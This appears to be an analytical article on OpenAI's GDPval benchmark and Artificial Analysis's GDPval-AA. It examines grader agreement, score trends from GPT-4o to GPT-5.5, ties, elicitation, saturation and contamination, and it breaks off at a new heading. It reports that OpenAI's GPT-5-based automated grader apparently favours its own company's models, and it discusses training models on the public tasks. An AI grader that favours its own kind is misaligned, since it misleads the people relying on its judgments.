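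The 23 per cent is better read as further evidence that many comparisons were close, and it would be wrong to add it back to GPT-5's score. Graders often disagree, so a second opinion on any set of losses will turn some of them into wins. The researchers re-examined only GPT-5's losses, though a second look at its wins would have turned some of those into losses. They note that the 23 per cent roughly fits the level of disagreement they had already found.

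### OpenAI's automated grader

Few organisations can afford a working year of expert time to grade each model, so OpenAI built an automated grader that runs on GPT-5 and offered it as a public service. The grader receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric experts wrote for the task, then picks the better deliverable.

The automated grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for two humans by the same formula. OpenAI describes this as only 5 per cent lower. But if chance agreement is about 51 per cent, two humans are 20 points above chance and the automated grader is 15 points above it, or about three-quarters of the above-chance agreement between humans. The grader is still useful because it is much cheaper and faster.

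The pattern of the automated grader's errors is more worrying than their number. The grader agreed less with humans when it judged OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier research showing that language models often favour their own output. Strong models produce closer contests, on which humans also disagree, but this can't fully explain the lower agreement, because the grader stayed nearer to the human level of agreement on other companies' models.

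Such a bias would make trends in scores especially unreliable. If the grader favours work that resembles its own, OpenAI's scores could rise as its models became more like GPT-5, even if professionals noticed no improvement.

OpenAI also marks 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. The grader has no internet access, struggles with sounds other than speech and can run only Python. The Python limit rules out three of the five software development tasks, although much of the other evidence about AI progress comes from software. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human comparison.

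### GDPval-AA, in which models judge models

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, called GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. Each model works in the same software, Stirrup, which lets it search the web, run code and view images over many steps. This makes the comparison fairer than in OpenAI's first round, which ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps. An AI judge compares two models' work on the same task and picks a winner or calls a tie. The judge isn't told which models did the work.

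The first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and allowed each model up to 100 steps, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that judge with a rotating panel and raised the limit to 250 steps. By November the panel consisted of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the firm drew one of the three for each comparison.

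The firm turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. In its usual form, if two models have ratings R₁ and R₂, the model rated R₁ should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64 per cent and a lead of 400 to 91 per cent. The firm looks for the set of ratings that makes the observed verdicts most likely. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1638 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1531, a gap that corresponds to Claude winning about 65 per cent of the time.

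This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. The firm therefore has to fix the scale by assigning one competitor a value. In June it set human performance at 1000. The current version, 2.1, instead sets one of DeepSeek's models at 1600 and includes an estimate of the judges' reliability in the calculation.

### Mollick's objection

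Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI at work, objected to GDPval-AA in a post on X in April 2026. An AI-generated news report, gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026), quotes him as writing that it is "not a good benchmark and needs to stop being reported". He praised Artificial Analysis for its transparency in general but argued that having Gemini judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing".

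The complaint about public questions is partly right. A developer can have a model practise the 220 tasks repeatedly and use an AI judge to select the best attempts, even though there is no answer key to memorise. Readers can't tell from GDPval-AA's ratings whether a model has practised this way or is better at office work in general.

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts more often than chance, so a model's preferences carry some information about what professionals prefer. But this is only indirect support for GDPval-AA. OpenAI's grader has a rubric for each task and compares a model's work with a person's, whereas the judges in GDPval-AA are asked only which submission responds better, and they compare the work of two models. Showing human experts a sample of the same pairs and counting how often they agreed with the judges would test GDPval-AA directly.

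Before Mollick's post, Artificial Analysis had addressed the narrower worry that Gemini might favour its own work. A summary of *Artificial Analysis*, an interview with the firm's founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, reports that they had tested Gemini extensively and found no such bias. That matters for the ranking of Google's models, but it doesn't answer Mollick, because a judge that is fair between companies can still rate work differently from an accountant or a nurse.

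The panel introduced in June reduced the influence of any one judge. But Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Mollick objected again on 16 June because the judges were still AI models, the questions were still public and it was unclear how the firm had established the human rating. The last objection is important because, on the usual formula, a rating of 1531 against a human rating of 1000 would mean that GPT-5.5 beat human experts more than 95 per cent of the time. Such a striking claim needs a clear account of whose work the judges compared and how often.

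In June, GDPval-AA had more weight than any other test in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking of AI models. The firm has since dropped it from the index but still publishes the ratings. AA-Briefcase now carries much of the index's weight for office work. Its tasks are private, which deals with the problem of public questions, but AI models still judge the work.

### Why the two sets of numbers do not join

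A GDPval score is the percentage of comparisons in which a model's work matches or beats a human expert's, as judged by other human experts. A GDPval-AA rating shows how a model ranks against other models, as judged by AI. Someone could convert between the two using the human rating of 1000, but the result would reflect the AI judges' opinion of the experts' work. The two tests also count ties differently and give models different tools.

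Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA can't be compared directly either. Blockchain.News reported a rating of 1,753 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, while its successor, Opus 4.8, had 1,638 in June. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis reset the scale, changed the judges and gave models more steps, so the lower rating doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse.

Comparisons within one version are safer. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is rated 1730, give or take 18 points, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, is rated 1866, give or take 26. The AI judges clearly preferred the newer model's work. But the three highest-rated models, from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, are within 10 points of one another, so their order could easily be due to chance.

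## The scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

Patwardhan and colleagues scored four OpenAI models in September 2025, and OpenAI published more GDPval scores as it released newer models. The table shows the share of comparisons that each model won or tied, and the gain over the previous flagship model. It gives no gain for o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, or for GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming.

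| Model | Released | Wins or ties (%) | Gain (points) | Months since last flagship | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5 | | | |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1 | | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 11 | about 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0 | 3.8 | 4 | about 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9 | 31.9 | 4 | about 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | early 2026 | 70.9 | | | |
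| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0 | 12.1 | 3 | about 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | about 1 |

The scores up to GPT-5 come from the paper's cost analysis. The later ones come from OpenAI's launch announcements: *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), the March 2026 announcement of GPT-5.4, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

Progress was uneven. GPT-5 scored only 3.8 points more than o3, and GPT-5.2 then gained about eight times as much in roughly the same time, though OpenAI numbered it as a smaller update.

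People who had been using o3 therefore had reason to find GPT-5 disappointing. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher on this test than o3, which OpenAI had released in April. But people who went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5 got an improvement of 26.5 points, most of which had already come with o3.

The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 covers two releases, because OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-5.1. In the launch table for GPT-5.2, OpenAI put GPT-5's result in the GPT-5.1 column. Some of the 31.9-point gain may therefore have come with GPT-5.1.

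Patwardhan and colleagues describe the scores up to GPT-5 as rising roughly linearly over time. This fits the data, since a straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 passes through about 32 per cent in April 2025, halfway between the scores of o4-mini and o3. But the description rests on only three release dates, and later scores rose faster. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent in December 2025, when the same line would have reached about 46 per cent.

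### Conflicting figures for the same models

The paper reports win rates, which it defines as how often graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human's. That definition excludes ties, but the figures seem to include them. The paper's win rate for GPT-5 is 39.0 per cent, which is close to the 38.8 per cent of comparisons that OpenAI reported in December 2025 as wins or ties. OpenAI reported outright wins in only 35.5 per cent.

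GPT-4o's scores are harder to reconcile. Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a report from the time of the launch, gives it 13.7 per cent wins and ties, compared with 12.5 in the paper. The two figures may come from different rounds of grading or different versions of the task set. Counting 12.5 per cent as wins and the other 1.2 as ties would explain the difference for GPT-4o, but the same reading doesn't work for GPT-5. The choice of figure makes little difference to the trend, since o3's gain over GPT-4o is 22.7 points with the paper's figure and 21.5 with Business Ghana's.

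It may, however, explain why OpenAI's launch announcement said in one place that performance had "more than doubled" from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and in another that it had "more than tripled in a year" (the models were released about 15 months apart). GPT-5's score is 3.1 times GPT-4o's if GPT-4o scored 12.5 per cent, and 2.8 times if it scored 13.7 per cent.

### How much of the December jump came from ties

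When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, it published enough detail to separate wins from ties. The shares of ties and losses below were calculated from its figures by subtraction. GPT-5.2 Pro is a version that spends more time on its answers.

| | Won (%) | Tied (%) | Lost (%) | "No ties" score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 3.3 | 61.2 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8 | 21.1 | 29.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0 | 14.1 | 25.9 | 67.6 |

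The headline score rose by 32.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the largest gain in the series, based on OpenAI's later figure of 38.8 for GPT-5. More than half of that gain (17.8 points) came from ties, and the other 14.3 points came from outright wins.

Some increase in ties makes sense, because graders have more trouble choosing when the model's work is closer in quality to the expert's. But GPT-5 already won more than a third of its comparisons, so many of them must have been close, and graders still called a tie only 3 per cent of the time. A sixfold rise in four months suggests that the grading may also have changed, for example through new instructions or different graders. OpenAI doesn't mention any such change.

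OpenAI doesn't define its "no ties" score. If the score simply excluded ties, GPT-5.2 would have scored 63.1 per cent, because it won 49.8 per cent of all comparisons and 78.9 per cent weren't ties. The reported score is 61.0 per cent, so graders probably had to name a preference even when the deliverables seemed equally good. If so, they preferred GPT-5.2's work in slightly more than half of its ties.

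Forced choice is the safest of the three measures for comparing the two models because it doesn't depend on how readily graders call a tie. It shows a gain of 23.9 points, which is about a quarter less than the headline figure but still larger than the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which took 11 months.

The breakdown also supports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 was its first model to perform at or above the level of human experts. With 21.1 per cent of comparisons tied, a model exactly as good as the experts would win or tie 60.6 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 scored about 10 points higher and won 1.7 comparisons for each one it lost.

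OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 give only the combined rate of wins and ties. Models with similar combined rates can differ much more in outright wins. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro is 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on wins or ties but 10.2 points ahead on outright wins.

### Tools, effort and chance

OpenAI's test setup differed between models. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. It ran GPT-5.2 at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting available in ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 at "xhigh", which it describes as slightly higher.

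In the revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report that raising the reasoning effort improved o3's score by up to 4.3 points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1. Better instructions, together with a choice among four attempts, added five points to GPT-5's win rate. Even if these two effects add up fully, they come to 11 points, well short of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. No published experiment isolates the effect of the new tools, which could be larger. But people who paid for GPT-5.2 also got those tools, so the improvement was real for them whether it came from the model or the software around it.

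Training aimed at office work probably also contributed. In its September announcement, OpenAI said it had further trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. Three months later, OpenAI presented GPT-5.2 as better at making spreadsheets and presentations, the kinds of deliverable that GDPval tasks require.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with 62.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, but the two models have the same score on GDPval. A large improvement in technical computer work can therefore leave GDPval scores unchanged, which makes it less likely that the rise in those scores merely reflects progress in programming.

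By spring 2026 the differences between OpenAI's best models had become very small. GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, a gain that could well be chance. If OpenAI collected 1,980 verdicts for each model, as it did in the first round, and every verdict were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. GPT-5.2 Pro had beaten the standard GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 Pro (82.0 per cent) and GPT-5.5 Pro (82.3 per cent) each scored slightly below the standard model of the same generation. Either the Pro versions' extra computing power no longer helped with these tasks, or the benefit no longer showed up in the headline score.

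### Sectors and occupations

GDPval's average score covers 44 occupations, and results varied widely among them. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2025 came close to parity with experts in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Several models were near parity in some individual occupations, but no model came close in others.

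The sector names are broader than the jobs tested. Four of the five wholesale occupations are sales jobs and the fifth is order clerk, so a good result in wholesale trade mostly means that models are good at sales paperwork. The government sector consists of compliance officers, social workers, recreation workers, police supervisors and administrative services managers. A model can do well there without being tested on drafting laws or setting a city's budget.

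Results for single occupations are also very imprecise. Each occupation has five graded tasks with nine verdicts each, or 45 verdicts in all. For a score near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 7 points if all the verdicts are independent. If the nine verdicts on each task always agree, because they all depend on the same human deliverable, it is 22 points. The actual error is somewhere in between. A chart that ranks 44 occupations by these scores will put many of them in the wrong order, so a lawyer or pharmacist can't learn much from their own profession's place on it. A sector with five occupations has 25 tasks, which cuts these errors by more than half.

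Models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Occupations differ in how long their tasks take and the kind of file they require, so some of the variation between sectors may have little to do with professional knowledge. Separating these effects would require many more than five tasks per occupation.

OpenAI's later announcements give only overall scores, but these limit how uneven the results can be across occupations. Each occupation has five tasks, so if GPT-5.5 won or tied every comparison in most occupations and only 40 per cent in the rest, its average of 84.9 per cent would allow at most 11 weak occupations out of 44. GPT-5 averaged roughly 40 per cent across all occupations in August 2025, so the gains since then must have reached at least three-quarters of them, provided that OpenAI was still using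 the same 220 tasks.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round with 47.6 per cent wins or ties, 8.6 percentage points ahead of GPT-5. OpenAI's launch announcement described Claude's score as "just under half", and the paper later used the same wording.

The size of Claude's lead is uncertain because OpenAI ran its competitors' models differently from its own. It used Claude, Gemini and Grok through their public apps. Claude's app had a new feature for creating and analysing files, and it handled files more reliably than Anthropic's API. The Gemini and Grok APIs also had problems with files. OpenAI ran its own models in a testing environment with web search, a tool for running code and preinstalled software libraries.

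Patwardhan and colleagues reasonably chose the apps to get the best work out of each competitor. But an app adds instructions and tools that outsiders can't inspect or adjust, and its maker can change them at any time. The scores therefore compare one company's finished product with another company's model in a test environment. It isn't clear which company this favours. Claude may have benefited from a feature built for making documents, while OpenAI could prepare its own environment with the tasks in mind. Improved instructions added five points to GPT-5's win rate, which would have closed more than half of its gap with Claude, but nobody made a similar effort to improve Claude's results.

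In April 2026, OpenAI published GDPval scores of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The announcement's note on settings covers only OpenAI's own models, so GPT-5.5's lead of 4.6 points over Claude warrants the same caution as Claude's earlier lead over GPT-5.

Google's deficit is too large to dismiss so easily, and it also appears in GDPval-AA, where every model uses the same software. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a GDPval-AA rating of 962 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. But the two tests give different results for how Gemini compares with people. Its GDPval-AA rating is slightly below the 1000 that Artificial Analysis assigned to human performance. In GDPval, it won or tied 67.3 per cent of its comparisons, which puts it ahead of the experts unless more than a third of the comparisons were ties.

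Comparisons within one company are more informative. Anthropic's score rose by 32.7 points in about eight months, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7. OpenAI could have tuned its own models for GDPval, but it had no reason to inflate Anthropic's scores, so Anthropic's gain is good evidence that models in general were improving at these tasks and that OpenAI had not just learned to do well on the test.

### What OpenAI reported after GPT-5.5

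OpenAI stopped including GDPval in its main results after April 2026. When it released the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, its table of professional tests had no score comparing the models with human experts. The table listed GDPval-AA ratings instead, along with results from an internal set of management consulting tasks and from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional projects in 55 fields.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, had a rating of 1,748 on GDPval-AA, 254 points above GPT-5.5. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 81 per cent of contests between the two. GDPval-AA uses the same public tasks on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had been almost level when people compared them with human experts. Comparing models with each other can reveal differences that a comparison with experts no longer shows, though the judges on GDPval-AA were AI models.

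GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include neither GDPval nor GDPval-AA, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had given no GDPval result. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reported that OpenAI said at the launch that the model probably marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which its charter defines as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This makes the omission awkward, because OpenAI built GDPval to compare models with people on such work.

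OpenAI gave no reason for leaving it out, but there are possible innocent explanations. GPT-5.5 lost only about 15 per cent of its comparisons, so a better model could not raise the score much, and each new score takes roughly a working year of experts' time. Harder tests also let OpenAI announce larger gains. On AutomationBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent, more than twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1.

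OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and again used Agents' Last Exam to show progress in professional work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also mentions a test of legal assignments. The launch coverage does not make clear whether OpenAI ran GDPval on the new model. Even if it did, the human-graded series would still lack scores for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

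Agents' Last Exam is now the closest thing to a continuation of GDPval. GPT-5.5 scored 46.9 per cent on it, GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6 and GPT-6 Astra 59.3, and a further 5.2 points would put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 64.5. Small differences also depend on the set-up. OpenAI's pages list GPT-5.6 Sol at both 52.7 and 53.6 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 40.5 per cent in July and 48.7 in September. But OpenAI's flagship models improved by five to seven points with each release, during months for which GDPval has no scores from human graders.

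## What a rising score says about the pace of progress

People who thought AI was still improving quickly cited GDPval as evidence. Professionals judged GPT-4o's work to be at least as good as an expert's in about one comparison in eight. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released 15 months later, they did so in nearly two in five. People who cited these results argued that scores could not have risen that much if models had stopped getting better at paid work.

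Several people said something similar within days of GDPval's publication. Patwardhan said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs* that she expected the trend to continue. Transformer called the pace of progress notable. Mollick, who later objected to GDPval-AA, took the human-graded test seriously. In *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, an issue of his newsletter One Useful Thing, he predicted that the next generation of models would beat experts on average if the pattern held.

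According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, presented results from several evaluations as evidence of continued exponential improvement. He compared sceptics to commentators who dismissed Covid-19 when its growth had already made a pandemic predictable.

Others questioned what the scores measured. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025) suggested that graders were favouring neat formatting even when the content was no better. It pointed to the results by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14 per cent on plain-text answers, but 45 to 50 per cent on PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and other files. GPT-5 had 22 per cent on plain text and 36 per cent on spreadsheets.

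If that is right, some of the rise since GPT-4o may have come from better presentation. But plain-text tasks come from different occupations than other tasks, and an expert's short email may leave a model little room to do better. The published results don't break down GPT-4o's score by file type, so readers can't check whether GPT-5 improved less on plain text.

One can also reject the stall claim without believing that progress was unusually fast. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a forum post, lowers its estimate of the chance that AI will automate all AI research by 2033, because a burst of very fast progress that had seemed plausible for 2025 didn't come.

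### Four models and three release dates

The "clear linear trend" that OpenAI announced is based on only three release dates, and a single jump would fit the scores about as well. Of the four models, only GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but didn't test it or GPT-4.5 on GDPval. So the 22.7-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 may have come gradually over 11 months, or mostly when models began to reason at length. The reasoning models in the first round span four months, and scores rose 3.8 points from o3 to GPT-5.

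That gain could be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 1.5 points if the nine verdicts on each task were independent, and about 4.6 points if they always agreed. The 26.5-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is much less likely to be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 4 points even if the nine verdicts always agreed.

The missing models also weaken GDPval as a reply to Marcus, who said that few companies found 2025 models much more useful than 2024 ones. GPT-4o came out in the first half of 2024, and o1-preview, released later that year, would have been harder to beat. GDPval shows a large improvement between spring 2024 and spring 2025, but not how much of it companies already had by the end of 2024.

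### The scores in log-odds

On GDPval, as on HumanEval, a gain near the maximum score looks smaller in percentage points than as a percentage reduction in errors. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a score p, correct for this. They are zero at 50 per cent and have no upper or lower limit. GPT-4o's score of 12.5 per cent gives log-odds of ln(0.125/0.875), or −1.95.

Elo ratings are also on a log-odds scale, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points. This conversion isn't exact for GDPval's headline score, which counts ties differently from Elo.

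| Step | Months | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 | 22.7 | −1.95 to −0.61 | 1.34 | 0.12 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 4 | 3.8 | −0.61 to −0.45 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 4 | 31.9 | −0.45 to 0.89 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 3 | 12.1 | 0.89 to 1.59 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.59 to 1.73 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

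In percentage points, the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is 40 per cent larger than the gain from GPT-4o to o3. In log-odds the two gains are equal, but the later one took about a third of the time. The slowdown in spring 2026 also looks milder in log-odds. GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 is half of GPT-5's gain over o3 in percentage points but nearly equal to it in log-odds, and it took less than half the time.

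Whichever scale is used, GPT-5 was a small step beyond o3, and progress sped up after it. The average gain was 0.10 log-odds a month from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and 0.26 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The unexplained rise in ties exaggerates the December jump, but going by OpenAI's "no ties" scores, the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was still 0.24 a month, twice the rate between GPT-4o and o3.

### Whether progress was exponential

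In March 2026, Mollick published a chart with an exponential curve running through five GDPval scores. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply on Substack, pointed out that the curve doubled every 237 days and would pass 100 per cent around 21 April. That is impossible, because the score is the percentage of comparisons in which a model matches or beats experts. The reply argued that a logistic curve made more sense, because it starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off below a maximum. It concluded that AI progress would slow and reach a plateau.

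A score capped at 100 per cent can't keep growing exponentially, but progress isn't necessarily slowing when the score levels off. If the score follows a logistic curve up to that cap, its log-odds rise in a straight line, which means the model is still improving at a constant rate relative to its human opponents. Similarly, a chess player who already beats an opponent 95 per cent of the time can become much stronger and gain only a few percentage points.

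The reply anticipates this objection, arguing that anyone who takes a percentage seriously must also take its ceiling seriously. That is fair when measuring how often a model matches these particular experts, but it's a poor reason to expect the models to stop improving.

The reply also says GPT-5.4's 12-point gain was smaller than every earlier step on Mollick's chart, and takes this as a sign of slowing. But in OpenAI's full series, GPT-5's gain over o3 was even smaller, and the next gain was the largest.

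The table extends three curves that pass through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5. All three gave poor predictions, and this mattered more than the choice of curve.

| | December 2025 (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 46 | 54 |
| Constant gain in log-odds | 49 | 60 |
| Exponential | 53 | 74 |
| OpenAI's latest model | 70.9 | 84.9 |

Even the exponential curve was too low on both dates, which gives some support to Mollick's statement in *The Twilight of the Chatbots* (One Useful Thing, June 2026) that GDPval and two measures of programming ability were "all increasing at a better than exponential rate". His statement reasonably describes GDPval from 2024 to the end of 2025, but it was out of date by June 2026 because the monthly gain in log-odds had fallen with each of the last two models.

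### Where the ceiling lies

Graders make mistakes and differ in taste, so even a model whose work was always better than the expert's would lose some comparisons. To estimate roughly how many, suppose that one deliverable in every pair is really better, that there are no ties, and that each grader picks the wrong one with probability e. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Human graders agreed 71 per cent of the time, so e is about 0.18, and a model whose work was always better would score about 82 per cent.

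GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have already passed that figure, so the assumptions are too pessimistic. Many of the comparisons behind the 71 per cent were close, and those are the ones graders disagree about most. GPT-4o's results are a better guide to comparisons where one side is far ahead. In those results, graders preferred the expert's work 87.5 per cent of the time. A model as far ahead of the experts as they were ahead of GPT-4o should therefore win about 87.5 per cent of its comparisons, and ties would raise its score a little. This suggests a practical ceiling between the high eighties and 100 per cent.

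Outright wins become harder to add as scores approach the top of the scale. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, note that on some tasks a model may not be able to improve much on the human deliverable. One GDPval task asks for an email answering a question about a government savings plan. If the expert's email is correct and clear, a model may at best tie, so Brand and Burnham prefer to measure the share of wins or ties. In February 2026, when the top score was 74 per cent, they already considered GDPval closer to saturation than the two other work tests they reviewed.

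The recent trend would look different if the highest possible score, c, were below 100 per cent. The formula for log-odds would then be ln(p/(c − p)). With c at 90 per cent, GPT-5.2 gained 0.40 a month over GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.39 a month over GPT-5.2, so the slowdown between December and March disappears. GPT-5.5 gained 0.23 a month over GPT-5.4, but that lead is small enough to be chance. The figures up to GPT-5 hardly change, because those models scored far below any plausible ceiling.

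GDPval-AA avoids this ceiling because it compares models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked GPT-5.4 first in March 2026 with a rating of 1667, GPT-5.5 first in late April with 1777, and Claude Opus 4.8 first by early June with 1890. The 110-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 corresponds to the newer model winning about 65 per cent of contests. In the human-graded test, the same two models are only about 25 Elo points apart.

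An AI judge gave these ratings, and the scale may have shifted between those dates. Even so, they suggest that the small gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is more likely due to saturation than to a sudden halt in progress.

Some progress would not affect a quality score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A turn is one step in which the model writes something or uses a tool. If their finished work were equally good, GDPval would give both models the same score.

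### Better prompts and longer reasoning

Scores also depend on how a model is used. Higher reasoning effort added up to 6.1 points to GPT-5's score, and better instructions combined with a choice among four attempts added five. GPT-5 could already read images, and the new instructions increased how often it used that ability to inspect its own work from 15 to 97 per cent of cases.

Each of these effects is larger than GPT-5's 3.8-point lead over o3. If the published scores come from high reasoning effort, as some charts in Patwardhan and colleagues' paper suggest, GPT-5 at its weakest setting would have scored about 33 per cent, below o3's 35.2. This may help explain why so many people found GPT-5 disappointing. Its router sent most questions to a fast model, so many people first tried something weaker than the version OpenAI tested.

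Elicitation can't explain the whole trend, because the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is more than twice the two effects combined, but it does make the timing of progress less certain. With the better prompt, GPT-5 might have scored about 44 per cent in August 2025. Its lead over o3 would then have been closer to nine points, and GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 closer to 27. Part of the apparent jump in December may have been ability that GPT-5 already had but that seldom showed up in its work. The prompt might have helped o3 as well, but the researchers didn't report trying it.

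Like the gains from GPT-5.2's new tools, these gains benefit the product's users, but they are weaker evidence that the model's knowledge or reasoning has improved. They should count when GDPval is used to track what AI can do at work, but researchers using it to study the underlying models should try to hold the set-up constant.

More reasoning also costs more. The Substack reply to Mollick suggests that benchmark gains may come largely from spending more on each answer. It cites a set of logic puzzles on which the leading model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt, compared with 28 cents for GPT-5.1 at medium effort. In GDPval's first round, GPT-5 cost about 11 times as much per task as GPT-4o, so extra computing probably accounts for some of the rise. But GPT-5 cost almost the same as o3, which was already far ahead of GPT-4o.

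Spending on the models matters even more for forecasts. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that a chart of scores against time doesn't show the rapid growth in computing power, staff and investment. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train models doubles every six months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. If that growth slowed, GDPval scores might rise more slowly too, even if researchers were making discoveries as fast as before.

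### Training for office work

The experimental version of GPT-5 improved on GDPval after further training, which shows that developers can train for this kind of test. OpenAI didn't report the size of the gain or describe the training material. A year later, it was open about its aims for released models. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional settings" (translated from the Dutch version) and says the model learned to leave unnecessary context out of its documents. OpenAI presents this as a selling point, which is reasonable because customers want better documents.

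A higher GDPval score reflects a real improvement if such training covered many kinds of office work. If the model instead practised tasks very similar to GDPval's, the score may overstate how well it handles other work. OpenAI has an unusual advantage here because it holds 1,100 unpublished tasks by the same writers in the same 44 occupations. There is no public evidence that it trained a released model on them, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

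Other companies could train their models on the 220 public tasks. Models in the first round can't have learned from the public release, because they were all on the market before OpenAI published the tasks. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which people cited against the claim that progress had stalled, is therefore free of this kind of contamination. Every later score, including GPT-5.2's, could be affected by it.

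Anthropic's gain of 32.7 points by April 2026 doesn't rule out contamination, since Anthropic also had access to the public tasks. But contamination probably raises scores less on GDPval than on a multiple-choice exam, because GDPval has no answer key to memorise.

The public tasks have also changed with age. Brand and Burnham found that more than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and that about 5 per cent assume a date that has now passed. One of these asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web search may now be able to look up what happened. If all the tasks with past dates went from certain loss to certain win, the score would rise by about five points. Two tasks depended on web pages that no longer worked, which could lower the score. These effects are small compared with a rise from 39 to 85 per cent, but larger than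 the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

OpenAI could settle much of this by having professionals grade the work of an old and a new model on a sample of the unpublished tasks. If the gap between the models were similar to the gap on the public tasks, leaked tasks could not explain the trend. To rule out training on the unpublished tasks as well, OpenAI would have to commission new ones.

### OpenAI as designer, tester and seller

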